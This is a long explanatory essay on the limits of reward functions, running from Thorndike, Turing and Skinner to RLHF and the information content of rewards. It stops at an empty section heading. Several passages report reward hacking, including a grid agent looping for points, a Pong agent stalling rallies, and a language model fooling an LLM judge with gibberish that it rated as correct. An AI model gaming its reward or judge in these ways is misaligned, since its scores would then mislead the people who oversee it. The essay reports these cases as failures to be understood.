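# Whether reward functions can specify complex behaviour: training by reward and punishment, and its limits in reinforcement learning

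## Rewards, policies and three meanings of "specify"

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. Its designers write a rule that gives its behaviour a numerical score, instead of showing it the right answers. A training algorithm then adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Engineers have trained game-playing programs, robots and language models this way. Popular accounts often compare the method to teaching a dog to sit by giving it biscuits, or raising a child with praise and scolding.

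Researchers disagree about how much complex behaviour a single numerical reward can produce. Some hold that maximising one such reward in a demanding enough environment would be enough to produce everything people call intelligence. Others hold that when this kind of training does produce complex behaviour, most of that behaviour comes from sources other than the reward.

### Agent, reward and return

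In a robot vacuum cleaner, the control program is the *agent*. The *environment* is everything the program cannot change at will, including the robot's own battery and motors as well as the floor and the dirt. At each time step the agent is in some *state*, here its position and battery charge, and takes an *action*, such as cleaning the next patch or heading for the dock. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose actions, usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. The *reward function* is the rule that gives each step a number, for example +1 for removing a patch of dirt, −3 if the battery dies and the owner has to carry the robot to the dock, and 0 otherwise. This reward is *scalar*, meaning it is a single number rather than several numbers or a message in words.

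The agent's training aims at the total over time, the *return*. Writing Rₜ₊₁ for the reward that follows the action at time t, the return from that time on is

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

where γ (gamma), the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. The smaller it is, the less a later reward counts.

Suppose the battery is low. If the robot carries on cleaning, it collects +1 for one more patch, then −3, then nothing. If it goes to the dock, it collects 0 and 0 while it charges, then +1 and +1. With γ = 0.9, carrying on has a return of 1 − 2.7 = −1.7, and docking has a return of 0.81 + 0.73, or about 1.5. With γ = 0.2, the order reverses, with 0.4 for carrying on and about 0.05 for docking. The rewards are the same in both cases, so the reward function and the discounting together rank policies from best to worst, as the computer scientist Brad Knox points out in *How to Specify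 Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. They rank policies by *expected* return, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probability.

### From the law of effect to the reward hypothesis

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike studied learning from consequences before computers existed. He shut hungry cats in puzzle boxes, with food just outside, and watched them scratch and bite until a movement happened to open the door. He drew the *law of effect* from experiments like this and stated it in full in 1911. According to this law, when satisfaction closely follows a response, the connection between the situation and the response grows stronger, and the animal is more likely to respond that way when the situation recurs. Discomfort weakens the connection, and greater satisfaction or discomfort produces a greater change.

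This law involves neither a sum nor a maximum. Those came from engineering, where Richard Bellman and others worked out in the 1950s how to control a system over time so as to maximise or minimise some running measure of its performance. Modern reinforcement learning combined the two lines of work in the 1980s. Richard Sutton, one of its founders, later stated the field's central assumption as the *reward hypothesis*, which says that any goal or purpose can be well described as maximising the total scalar reward that the agent can expect to receive over time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) dates Sutton's statement to 2004.

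Thorndike made an empirical claim about how an animal's habits change, whereas Sutton made a claim about what a goal is, which would apply even to a creature that never learned anything. Sutton's claim holds only for goals that meet certain requirements, which Bowling and colleagues set out to state in full.

### What a reward does in training

The simplest *policy-gradient* method shows what becomes of the number. Let θ stand for the policy's parameters (the adjustable weights of the network) and π(a | s, θ) for the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. The agent acts, the reward function returns R, and the training algorithm changes the parameters by

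Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a | s, θ)

Here α is a step size, and the gradient, ∇ log π, is the direction to move the parameters to make the action just taken more probable. The reward R multiplies the gradient, so a larger positive reward produces a longer step in that direction, and a negative reward produces a step in the opposite direction. In a task with many steps, the return from that action onward replaces R, so the action also gets credit for later rewards.

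One can calculate the update by hand when the policy has a single parameter, θ. The robot docks with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ) and otherwise carries on cleaning, so at θ = 0 it does each half the time. The gradient is then +0.5 if it docks and −0.5 if it carries on. If it docks and earns +1, a step size of 1 moves θ from 0 to 0.5, which raises the probability of docking from 50% to about 62%.

The policy never receives the reward in this procedure. Ringer makes this point in *Models Don't "Get Reward"* by criticising the usual biscuit story, in which a dog likes biscuits, learns that sitting brings them, and sits to get more. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system acts, the designers' code scores the record of what it did, and an algorithm then changes the weights. Ringer suggests that a closer comparison would be to tell a hundred dogs to sit, breed from those that do and kill the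 rest. This eventually produces a dog that sits, though no dog ever got a biscuit. The breeding comparison is also rough, because the update gradually adjusts one set of weights rather than selecting among a hundred, but it correctly places the reward outside the system being trained. Designers can give the agent the reward as an input, but the common methods don't need it. Alex Turner goes further in *Reward is not the optimization target*, arguing that trained agents will not come to value reward for its own sake.

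An animal can come to want a food by tasting it, a change that the bare update cannot represent. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, a review of research on animal motivation, describes hungry rats that learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for food pellets and the other for a sugar solution. When the experimenters made the rats thirsty instead of hungry, the rats worked harder for the sugar solution only if they had first had a chance to drink it while thirsty. The drink did not reward either action, but it changed what the solution was worth to the rats, and their behaviour changed to match. A policy trained by the update above stores only the probability of each action, and changing those probabilities takes more scored attempts.

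For an animal, *reward* therefore means at least two things, an experience and a change in habits. *On the origin of the reward function* (2025) takes the vocabulary back from machines to animals, treating food as a positive number in an innate reward function and pain as a negative one. Even in this account, the number for food depends on the animal's motivational state, and learning plays a key part in how that state affects it.

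Thorndike's theory fits the machine better than it fits the thirsty rats. As the psychologist Eliot Hearst describes it, satisfaction stamped in a bond between situation and response. Animals came, loosely speaking, to feel like making a particular response in a particular situation, without expecting anything from it. The process was automatic and mechanical, much like a policy-gradient update. Some animal behaviour does fit the theory. In an experiment that Adams published in 1982, rats that had earned a hundred rewards by pressing a lever pressed much less once the experimenter had made the food nauseating to them. Rats that had earned five hundred rewards kept pressing out of habit.

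### Punishment as a lower number

In this framework a punishment is just a lower reward, and it need not be negative. If the robot at θ = 0 receives +1 for docking and −1 for carrying on, the parameter moves by +0.5 whichever action it takes, because a step away from carrying on is a step towards docking. If the rewards are instead 5 for docking and 3 for carrying on, the parameter moves by +2.5 after docking and by −1.5 after carrying on, which again averages +0.5. A reward of 3 therefore acts as a punishment when the alternative gives 5. The individual steps vary more, which makes learning noisier, so practitioners usually subtract a baseline from the reward before using it.

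In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward raises every return by c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ), as long as the discount factor γ is below 1. Since every policy gains the same amount, the ranking of policies and the best behaviour don't change. For example, with c = 1 and γ = 0.9, every policy gains 10.

If the agent can end the episode, adding a constant c to every reward raises the return of a T-step run by c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), so longer runs gain more than shorter ones when c is positive. If docking ends the robot's working day, a large enough bonus per step will keep it out after the floor is clean, and a large enough penalty per step will make it dock while the floor is still dirty. Knox gives a general condition under which a shift is harmless, which is that all possible trajectories from any given state have the same length.

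His example is a grid of cells in which an agent should reach a goal cell as fast as possible, with no discounting. A reward of −1 per step does the job, since the return is then the travel time with a minus sign. A reward of +1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for any other step looks more helpful and is much worse. The agent can step back, step forward for another point, and go on like that for ever. Subtract 1 from each of those rewards, so that a step towards the goal earns 0 and any other step −1, and the best policy goes straight to the goal. The gap between a good move and a bad one is the same in both versions. (Knox still counts the repaired version as misaligned, because it tallies wrong moves where the designer cared about time, and it breaks if someone moves the goal.)

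The sizes of the rewards matter as well as their order. Knox imagines a self-driving car that earns 10 for reaching its destination, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. These rewards rank the three outcomes correctly. But a policy that arrives nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time has an expected return of 9 − 5 = 4, which is higher than the return for staying parked, though few passengers would prefer it. Knox and his colleagues also checked whether nine reward functions from published work on autonomous driving even got the order right. Seven of them scored a drive that crashes halfway above staying parked.

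### Three questions in one word

To say that a reward function "specifies" a behaviour can mean three different things, and the dispute about reward tends to run them together.

*Expressibility* is the question of whether any reward function exists under which only the wanted behaviour scores best. Suppose the owner wants the robot to turn left or right at random, with equal probability, when it leaves its dock. Any reward for the current state and action that makes both turns equally good also makes always turning left as good as choosing at random.

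*Learnability* is whether a learner can find the wanted behaviour from that reward in a feasible amount of experience. A robot that earns +1 only when the entire flat is spotless has a sensible reward, but if it starts out moving at random, it may never receive it.

*Generalisation* concerns whether the learned behaviour carries over to situations in which it was never rewarded during training. If the dock stood by the front door in every flat the robot trained in, the robot may have learned to go to the front door rather than to the dock.

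The objection that trial and error would take too long in a real kitchen is about learnability, and a proof that a suitable reward exists does not answer it. Success in training also does not show how the robot will behave in a different flat.

### The two claims

The best-known defence of reward is *Reward is enough* (2021), by Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton. The paper's hypothesis is that intelligence, with all its associated abilities, can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward by an agent acting in its environment. One example is a squirrel whose only goal is to be less hungry. To achieve this, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to hide them, remember where they are, and even mislead other squirrels about the hiding places. Another example is a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness. To do really well, it would have to follow conversation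 to predict messes, and persuade the children to make fewer.

Nobody writes these abilities into the reward. The environment makes the reward hard to get without them, and the hypothesis allows that many simple rewards would work equally well, so much depends on the environment. Lecture slides on the paper, also titled *Reward is Enough*, propose "Interaction + Goals are enough" as perhaps the better title. They describe the natural world as rich enough and most environments in reinforcement-learning research as definitely not rich enough, and they leave efficient learning as an open problem for the field. Sutton has since applied the idea in a company. Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* presents Oak Lab, which the two men founded to build agents that learn continually from their own experience rather than from people.

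In a reply titled *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022), an AI researcher at JPMorgan Chase, grants that reinforcement learning is useful in practice but denies that reward maximisation explains knowledge, perception, social intelligence, language, generalisation or imitation. He traces the idea to *Homo economicus*, the model in economic theory of a person who always maximises, and finds that the idea largely overlaps with radical behaviourism, the school of psychology that sought to explain behaviour by its history of reinforcement.

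In its strongest form, the critics' argument is that reward explains very little about how an agent learns complex behaviour, not just that learning from it is slow. A score doesn't show which of the agent's many recent actions earned it. Before the agent can learn from the score, something has to divide its sensory input into situations, keep the possible actions few enough to try, and retain the past long enough to connect a reward with its cause. A designer can supply much of this by hand for a board game, but in a complex, changing world no situation recurs exactly. A past reward is then useful only to a learner that can already tell in which respects the present situation resembles the earlier one. On this view, whatever supplies that ability is the intelligent part of the system.

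## Turing's child machine: how much a reward can tell a learner

The British mathematician Alan Turing argued in 1950, before reinforcement learning existed, that a score carries too little information to teach with. Two years earlier, he had tried to train a machine with signals of pleasure and pain.

### The P-type machine

Turing described his *P-type machine* in a 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*. It existed only on paper, and he worked through its steps by hand. The machine is always in one of a number of situations, and a table lists the action for each. Most entries start out blank. When the machine reaches a situation with a blank entry, it picks an action at random, enters it tentatively and carries it out. A pain signal from the teacher cancels all tentative entries, and a pleasure signal makes them permanent.

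Suppose ten entries are blank, each with two possible actions, and the teacher gives pleasure only when all ten are right. Filling them at random takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attempts on average to succeed. If the teacher instead gives pleasure for any good move, the signal also fixes any bad entries that are tentative at the time, and later pain can't remove them.

Turing managed to organise a paper machine so that it could carry out any computation. He first ran it under continuous pain for thousands of steps, so that it would not retain anything it tried, and watched its actions until he could work out which situation it was in. He found the technique a little disappointing because nobody teaches a child that way. Two years later, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* reported that he had taught one such machine a few things, but by a method too unorthodox for him to count as a real success.

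Some fifty years later, Rouly ran the P-type method on a computer. *Artificial Intelligence Using P-Type Unorganised Machines* describes 255 simulated mice, each of which had to find by smell the one working feeding station out of four. Most starved. Three survived until Rouly stopped the program, and their tables showed that they had learned to stay near the food and not explore. In a control group of 255 mice that could smell but not learn, none survived, so the pleasure signal probably taught the three something. They also had help that Turing's machine lacked, because the program chose from a library of movements that Rouly had prepared to suit a mouse.

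### Reciting a poem by yes and no

Turing's 1950 paper proposes writing a program that resembles a child's mind and then educating it, partly because programming an adult mind directly would take so much labour. He guessed that a machine would need no more than a billion binary digits of storage to pass for a person in typed conversation. At his own rate of about a thousand digits a day, sixty programmers would need some fifty years to write that much.

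Turing defined reward and punishment for such a machine much as Thorndike had for cats, but without referring to satisfaction. He thought such signals could be "at best" a part of teaching. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, he argued, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. His example was "Casabianca", Felicia Hemans's poem about a boy on a burning ship, which generations of schoolchildren learned by heart. A child who had to discover the text as in a game of Twenty Questions, with a blow for every "no", would be very sore by the end.

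The arithmetic uses the *bit*, the amount of information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. If the probability of "yes" is p, the answer carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, which reaches its maximum of 1 when p is one half. A run of n answers can separate at most 2ⁿ possibilities, so twenty questions can pick one object out of 1,048,576.

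A pupil who knows no English has to pick each character of the poem from 27 options, the 26 letters and the space, which takes about log₂ 27 ≈ 4.75 yes-or-no answers. The opening line, "The boy stood on the burning deck", has 33 characters and so needs about 157 answers. The whole poem has forty lines and roughly 1,200 characters, so it needs about 5,700 answers, half of them blows.

A pupil who knows English can do much better, because after "The boy stood on the burn" the next letters are easy to guess. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next letter of a text and estimated in 1951 that English carries about one bit per letter. At that rate, the pupil needs about 1,200 answers to learn the poem. By using a knowledge of English that the blows did not teach, the pupil avoids nearly four blows in five.

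Even these figures overstate how much a learner can get from reward, because they assume it can choose questions that split the remaining possibilities in half, as a player of Twenty Questions can, rather than only act and receive a score. If the child has to name a letter and the teacher answers right or wrong, finding each letter takes 14 guesses on average. If the teacher reacts only to a complete line, there are 27³³ possible first lines, or about 10⁴⁷. The obstacle is then learnability, since the child will never earn the first reward.

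Each trial also gives less information when success is rare. If one trial in 1,000 succeeds, a trial gives an average of H(0.001), or about 0.011 bits. Most of this comes from the successes, which give about 10 bits each. A failure gives only about 0.0014 bits because the learner already expected it.

Turing's remedy was to add what he called "unemotional" channels of communication. The teacher would use rewards and punishments to train the machine to obey orders in some symbolic language, and then send the orders through the other channels. In his sketch of a machine with built-in logic, the teacher says "Do your homework now", and the machine records that the teacher said so. It already holds the proposition that everything the teacher says is true. From these two propositions it derives the command, and it is built to carry out any command it has established. Turing expected the language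 to greatly reduce the number of rewards and punishments needed. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy and learned through touch, as evidence that the particular channel matters little. People now correct language models in words through a similar channel.

### Information that does not come from the teacher

Turing's limit applies only to the information the teacher sends. A robot vacuum cleaner also has a camera and a bumper, and every collision is evidence about where the furniture is, whether or not anyone scores it. Once the robot has a map of the flat with 64 places on it, six yes/no answers are enough to identify where its owner wants it to go, and the owner doesn't have to convey the route. The squirrel in *Reward is enough* can learn about its surroundings in the same way.

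Whether a learner benefits from what it observes depends on its algorithm. The basic policy-gradient update leaves the weights unchanged as long as every reward is zero, however much the robot has seen. An algorithm that also trains the robot to predict its next camera image can learn from every step.

Turing was also thinking of a human teacher, who gets tired. A program that keeps score in a game can give a billion rewards. At 0.011 bits per trial, a billion trials yield up to 11 million bits, about two thousand times what a pupil who knows no English needs to learn "Casabianca", though much of that information will repeat what earlier trials settled. Automatic scoring is therefore a good answer to Turing's arithmetic wherever somebody can write the scoring program, but for many tasks nobody knows how.

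### A backflip from 900 comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addressed tasks that people can recognise but can't easily put into a formula. The best known is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. A person watches two clips of the robot, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them. A neural network called the *reward model* learns to predict these choices. It assigns a number to each step of the robot's behaviour, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the robot on those numbers while the person keeps comparing new clips.

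To get from choices to numbers, the method adds up the predicted rewards over each clip, giving totals r₁ and r₂, and assumes that the person prefers clip 1 with probability

e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

A lead of 1 then means a 73% chance that the person picks that clip, and a lead of 2 means 88%. On the same principle, the difference between two chess players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other.

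The robot learned to flip, land upright and flip again after about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. According to OpenAI's post announcing the work, *Learning from human preferences*, the robot gained about 70 hours of experience in that time, simulated much faster than real time. The clips the person compared add up to between half an hour and an hour, or around one per cent of that experience, and the reward model scored the rest.

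OpenAI describes this as 900 bits of feedback, which is an upper limit. Christiano and colleagues' algorithm assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time, so 5% of their answers will be wrong. At that error rate, even a perfectly chosen question yields only 1 − H(0.05) ≈ 0.71 bits. Under that assumption, the person supplied at most about 640 bits.

The backflip needed 900 answers, fewer than the roughly 1,200 that a pupil who knows English would need to discover "Casabianca". The poem is an arbitrary text, so the pupil can't work out the next word by practising recitation. The robot's body and the simulated gravity rule out most ways of turning over in the air, and the robot can discover which ones by practising, without asking the person. The person's answers had to pick out a backflip from the movements such a body can make, and the robot learned how to perform it through 70 hours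 of practice.

In the usual versions of the robotics tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over. The researchers found that these endings reveal part of the task even when the agent can't see the reward, so they removed them from their experiments. Leaving them in would give the agent information that a count of rewards doesn't include.

On eight standard robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons performed almost as well as agents trained on the real reward function. On Atari video games, 5,500 comparisons gave mixed results. In Qbert, the agent trained on human choices never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. In Enduro, a driving game, people favoured any progress towards overtaking another car, and the agent trained on their choices outperformed one trained with the same kind of algorithm on the game's own score. An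 agent trained on the score rarely overtakes by chance, so the score gave it little to learn from.

When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the goal, because the early clips contained little of the behaviour that the agent later developed. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to win any, and kept the same rally going indefinitely.

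In language-model training, the method became *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, in which people compare two pieces of text instead of two clips. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way outperformed a 12-billion-parameter model trained only on examples. The people comparing summaries tended to prefer longer ones, and the models drifted to the maximum length allowed. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls such comparisons a proxy signal. Developers use them because they can't write down precisely what people want from a model's output.

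### One bit per attempt

Some tasks for language models have answers that a program can check. In mathematics, developers can give a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. The model may write thousands of *tokens* (short pieces of text) before it receives that one number.

*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, makes what is in effect Turing's argument. It says that learning from worked text provides information in proportion to the number of tokens, whereas a reward at the end provides a roughly fixed amount per attempt, about one bit. The company tested this with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. Each weight matrix W becomes W + γBA, where γ is a fixed scaling factor and B and A are two thin matrices. At rank 1, the smallest setting, B is a single column and A a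 single row. If training by reward puts little information into a model, such a small addition should have room for all of it.

The experiment used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which makes 320,000 bits at one bit per attempt. The rank-1 addition to Llama 3.1 8B has about three million adjustable numbers, and training it worked as well as training all eight billion of the model's parameters. In training on text, low-rank additions did worse than full training once the data exceeded their capacity. This contrast supports the argument better than the tie alone, which could also mean that full training was wasteful for some other reason. At one bit per attempt, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained by reward, received at most 5.3 million bits from its 5.3 million attempts.

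One bit per attempt is an overestimate when the problems are hard. The algorithm in these experiments subtracts the average reward of the 32 attempts from each attempt's reward, so if all 32 fail, every difference is zero and the weights don't change. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will fail all 32 about 97% of the time.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that a language model gets about 3 bits of training signal per token in *pretraining*, the first stage of its training, in which it learns to predict text. At that rate, 10,000 tokens of text would provide 30,000 bits, while a 10,000-token attempt at a problem provides one. The size of the gap depends on the task, though. If a question has only two possible answers, telling a learner it was wrong gives it as much information as telling it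 the answer.

The number of bits a learner receives is also a poor measure of the ability it gains. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, models trained by reward learned to check their own work and abandon approaches that weren't working, even though the reward carried little information. *Bits That Count*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, suggests how this could happen. It finds that bringing out an ability a model already has takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching the model to reach a comparable level. Similarly, the robot needed only six answers because it already had a map of the flat.

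Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, objects that reinforcement learning uses the one bit to judge every step of an attempt alike. In October 2025, in Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he compared it to "sucking supervision through a straw". He imagined a hundred attempts at a mathematics problem, of which three reach the right answer. The algorithm then makes every token in those three more likely, including the wrong turns the model took before it found the solution. A person would review the work and decide which parts had gone well. The P-type machine had the same defect, since one pleasure signal made all its tentative entries permanent.

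Karpathy calls this noise, and some of it averages out. A wrong turn that lowers the chance of success appears more often in failed attempts, so over enough attempts the training makes it rarer. But a detour that only wastes time doesn't affect the final answer, so a reward for the answer alone doesn't discourage it. Karpathy still doesn't want to go back to pure imitation. He grants that reward can lead a model to solutions no person would have shown it, and calls the earlier methods much worse.

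Scoring every step would give the learner many numbers per attempt, but Karpathy told Patel that this hadn't worked because nobody has a good automatic way to give partial credit. Laboratories have tried using a second language model as the judge, but the model in training finds outputs that fool it. In one case the reward suddenly jumped to a perfect score. The solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which had never appeared in the judge's training and which it rated as certainly correct. Such a judge gives the learner far more than one bit per attempt, but much of that information can be wrong.

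### A full bit of entropy and no information

Human comparisons have a related weakness, because people don't always notice what matters in the two texts before them. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models a person who prefers reply 1 to reply 2 with probability

σ(η + βΔ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

Here Δ is how much better reply 1 would seem after full consideration, β is the attention the person gives to the difference, and η is a default tendency, such as a preference for a familiar format. With β = 1 and η = 0, this is the formula from the backflip experiment.

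Suppose there is no default tendency, and reply 1 is equally likely to be one point better or one point worse. The choices then split evenly, so each label has an *entropy* of one bit, meaning that nobody can predict it better than a coin toss. The label carries 0.16 bits of information about which reply is better when β is 1, 0.044 bits when β is 0.5, and 0.0018 bits when β is 0.1. When β is 0 it carries none, though its entropy is still one bit.

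When attention is low, the information falls with the square of β. Xing shows that any method needs at least 4 labels when β is 1, and at least 325 when β is 0.1, to decide which of the two replies is better with at most a 5% chance of error. Under a standard reward model, an even split implies that the two replies are about equally good, but it could also mean that one of them contains a serious mistake that few people spot.

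Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. For example, three replies might have true values of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, with C's faults obvious beside B but easy to miss beside A. If people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time, the majority is right about every pair. But over a hundred comparisons of each pair, A wins 120 times and B wins 128, so the standard reward model ranks B first. Collecting more labels of the same kind would only increase the model's confidence in the wrong order.

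Xing looked for traces of this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two language models. If a single score per model explained the votes, A's lead over C in log-odds of winning would equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. In 15,001 votes on 32 models, the departures from this rule were larger than chance would explain (p = 0.008) but small, as the best set of single scores lost only 0.0034 bits per comparison. The votes are consistent with the theory but only weak evidence for it, because pooling many people and prompts could produce the same pattern without any lapse of attention, and the effect weakens when Xing counts ties as half a win for each model.

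A laboratory task with a known right answer gives better evidence that labels leave out information. Twenty-five people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. Each choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. The time people took to choose carried 0.035 bits about the size of the gap. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. Judging angles is simpler than judging essays, and a slow answer can have other causes. But response times provide information beyond the label without extra effort from the person, and companies that collect comparisons for language models typically record them already.

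## Raccoons and pigs: where animal training by reward broke down

Turing wanted to give his pupil instructions in words because rewards carry so little information. Animal trainers mostly can't use words. Even so, in the 1940s the American psychologist B. F. Skinner and his students taught pigeons tasks that seemed to need instructions. Skinner called a reward a *reinforcement*, meaning anything that follows a behaviour and makes the animal more likely to repeat it. Changing behaviour through its consequences is called *operant conditioning*.

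### Teaching a pigeon to name a suit

Skinner's main technique was *shaping*, or rewarding successive approximations to a behaviour. The trainer first rewards something the animal already does, then gradually raises the standard. In *How to Teach Animals* (1951), Skinner explained the technique to readers who wanted to try it at home. One of his projects was teaching a pigeon to look at a playing card and peck the name of its suit.

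The trainer first needs a fast signal, because a delay of even one second destroys much of a reward's effect, and food takes longer than that to deliver. Skinner recommended a "cricket", a toy that makes a sharp click. The trainer clicks, drops a few grains into a hungry bird's dish, and repeats this until the bird responds to the click at once. The click is then a *conditioned reinforcer*, a signal that works as a reward because food has regularly followed it. It marks the exact movement that earned the food, which helps with *credit assignment*, the problem of working out which earlier action led to a reward.

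The trainer next hangs a playing card on the wall of the cage and rewards movements that lead towards pecking it. Skinner described this stage in detail for a dog learning to touch a cupboard handle with its nose. If the dog sits still, the trainer rewards any movement. The trainer then clicks only when the dog turns towards the cupboard, then only when it moves nearer, and finally only when it brings its nose close to the handle. If the trainer waits too long for the next step, the dog may stop doing the previous one and need to be taught it again. Skinner said that even a beginner usually needs no more than five minutes.

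Once the pigeon pecks cards reliably, the trainer puts up four small cards printed SPADES, HEARTS, DIAMONDS and CLUBS, and rewards the bird for pecking them. Then the trainer covers these names, places a playing card above them and rewards the bird a few times for pecking that. In the final stage, the trainer uncovers the names when the bird pecks the playing card, for example the three of diamonds. The bird gets a click and grain if it then pecks DIAMONDS, but any other choice is followed by half a minute of darkness and another try with the same card. After each correct choice, the trainer changes the suit.

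Skinner expected the bird to become almost perfect if the trainer made few mistakes. The bird only has to learn which printed pattern goes with which kind of card, not understand the words.

A trainer who rewarded only the complete sequence would face the same problem as the teacher who reacts only to a complete line of "Casabianca". Rewarding each step in turn avoids it. If there are three steps, and the bird performs each one once in ten attempts after mastering the one before, the first successes take about 30 attempts, plus the practice needed to make each step reliable. If only the complete sequence were rewarded, the first success would take about 1,000.

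In reinforcement learning terms, the trainer uses a series of reward functions and switches to the next when the animal is ready. The last one, grain for the right name, does not include the earlier ones. Software designers add intermediate rewards for the same reason, but they usually have to write them before training starts, whereas Skinner's trainer watches the bird and adjusts them along the way. Skinner thought the trainer's skill at this limited the method as much as the animal's abilities did. Pigeons, chickens, cats and small dogs learned to play tunes of four or five notes on a toy piano, but the rules for rewarding them soon became too complicated for a casual experimenter.

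### A missile, a bowling alley and a Dalmatian

Skinner's most ambitious application of reward training was Project Pigeon, a wartime attempt to guide missiles with birds. In a test in 1940, a harnessed pigeon steered a moving hoist with its head and reached grain at the centre of a target. In later versions, the birds responded dangerously late to a distant target, and their natural way of pursuing things did not suit a missile, so the team redesigned the equipment around pecking. A lens threw an image of the target onto a plate in front of the bird, and the bird earned grain for pecking the image. When the image moved off centre, the pecks let more air through the valves on one side, and the difference in pressure produced a steering signal.

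The team trained birds to keep pecking for minutes without food by giving them grain only occasionally. One bird kept a simulated missile aimed at a street intersection on an aerial map for five minutes. Skinner writes in *Pigeons in a Pelican* (1960) that a committee of scientists watched a pigeon track its target perfectly in 1944 and found it funny, and that the government ended the project before any pigeon had steered a real missile. Six years later, birds left over from the project still pecked at their target immediately.

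While working on the project in 1943, Skinner and two graduate students, Keller Breland and Norman Guttman, also taught a pigeon to bowl by swatting a small wooden ball at toy pins with its beak. According to Peterson (2001), in *The World's First Look at Shaping*, Skinner had never shaped an animal by hand before, because his earlier apparatus delivered the rewards automatically. In a passage reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 11*, Skinner recalls that Breland was so impressed that he gave up a promising career in psychology for the "commercial production of behavior".

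In 1952, a sceptical journalist from *LOOK* magazine brought Skinner a young Dalmatian named Agnes and asked him to make her run up a wall. Skinner used the photographer's flash as the conditioned reinforcer and rewarded her for raising her head to higher and higher stripes on the wall. Within 20 minutes, she was running up the wall. Skinner had claimed the year before that all normal dogs learn about equally easily by this method. Peterson doubts that every breed could have learned the trick that quickly, because Dalmatians are notorious for jumping up. He also suspects that the stripes, which Skinner had put up to help him judge heights, gave Agnes something to jump at.

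### The raccoon and the pig

Keller Breland and his wife Marian, who had also worked on Project Pigeon, founded a company that trained animals for zoos, fairs, shop displays and television. Their first report, in 1951, was wholly optimistic, but *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) described a pattern of failures. By then the Brelands had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, including reindeer, cockatoos and whales.

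In one failure, the Brelands tried to train a tame raccoon with a good appetite to put coins in a metal box for food. It quickly learned to pick up a coin, but when they introduced the box, it had trouble letting go. It rubbed the coin against the inside, pulled it out and clutched it for several seconds before dropping it and receiving its food. The Brelands then required two coins for each reward. The raccoon rubbed them together and dipped them into the box without releasing them, sometimes for minutes. The rubbing got worse over time, although it earned no food, and the Brelands gave up the display.

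Pigs had to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five for each reward. At first the pigs ran eagerly back and forth. Over weeks or months, one pig after another began to drop each coin on the way, push it along the ground with its snout, toss it in the air and drop it again. Eventually a pig needed about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and didn't earn enough to eat in a day. The Brelands wondered whether the pigs were not hungry enough, but making them hungrier intensified the behaviour.

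The chickens' failures were more informative. The birds had to peck plastic capsules off a slide so that customers could collect the toys inside, but about a fifth of them started dragging the capsules into the cage and pounding them on the floor. They almost never did this while a trainer placed the capsules by hand, but started once the capsules rolled down the slide. In another display, chickens pulled a loop to swing a toy baseball bat. When the Brelands removed the cage to take photographs, the birds chased the ball all over the field and pecked at it, though they had never had access to it before or been rewarded for chasing it.

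Breland and Breland called this *instinctive drift*. When an animal has strong instincts close to the behaviour it has learned, those instincts intrude as training continues, even if they delay the food or prevent the animal from getting it. In each case the intruding behaviour resembled the species' way of obtaining food. Raccoons rub and wash their prey, which can remove the shell of a crayfish. Pigs root in the ground, and chickens hammer at seed pods and insects.

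Keller and Marian Breland blamed these failures on three assumptions that psychologists had made without stating them: that an animal arrives in the laboratory as a blank slate, that differences between species don't matter, and that trainers can attach any response about equally well to any stimulus.

The Brelands picked their cases more or less at random from their own failures. They give few counts and no controlled comparisons, so the paper doesn't show how often training fails because of instinct. Four in five chickens did learn to deliver the capsules properly. According to the textbook publisher Macmillan, the company's raccoons also learned to shoot basketballs, so they could learn to let go of some objects.

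### What rats blame for sickness and for shock

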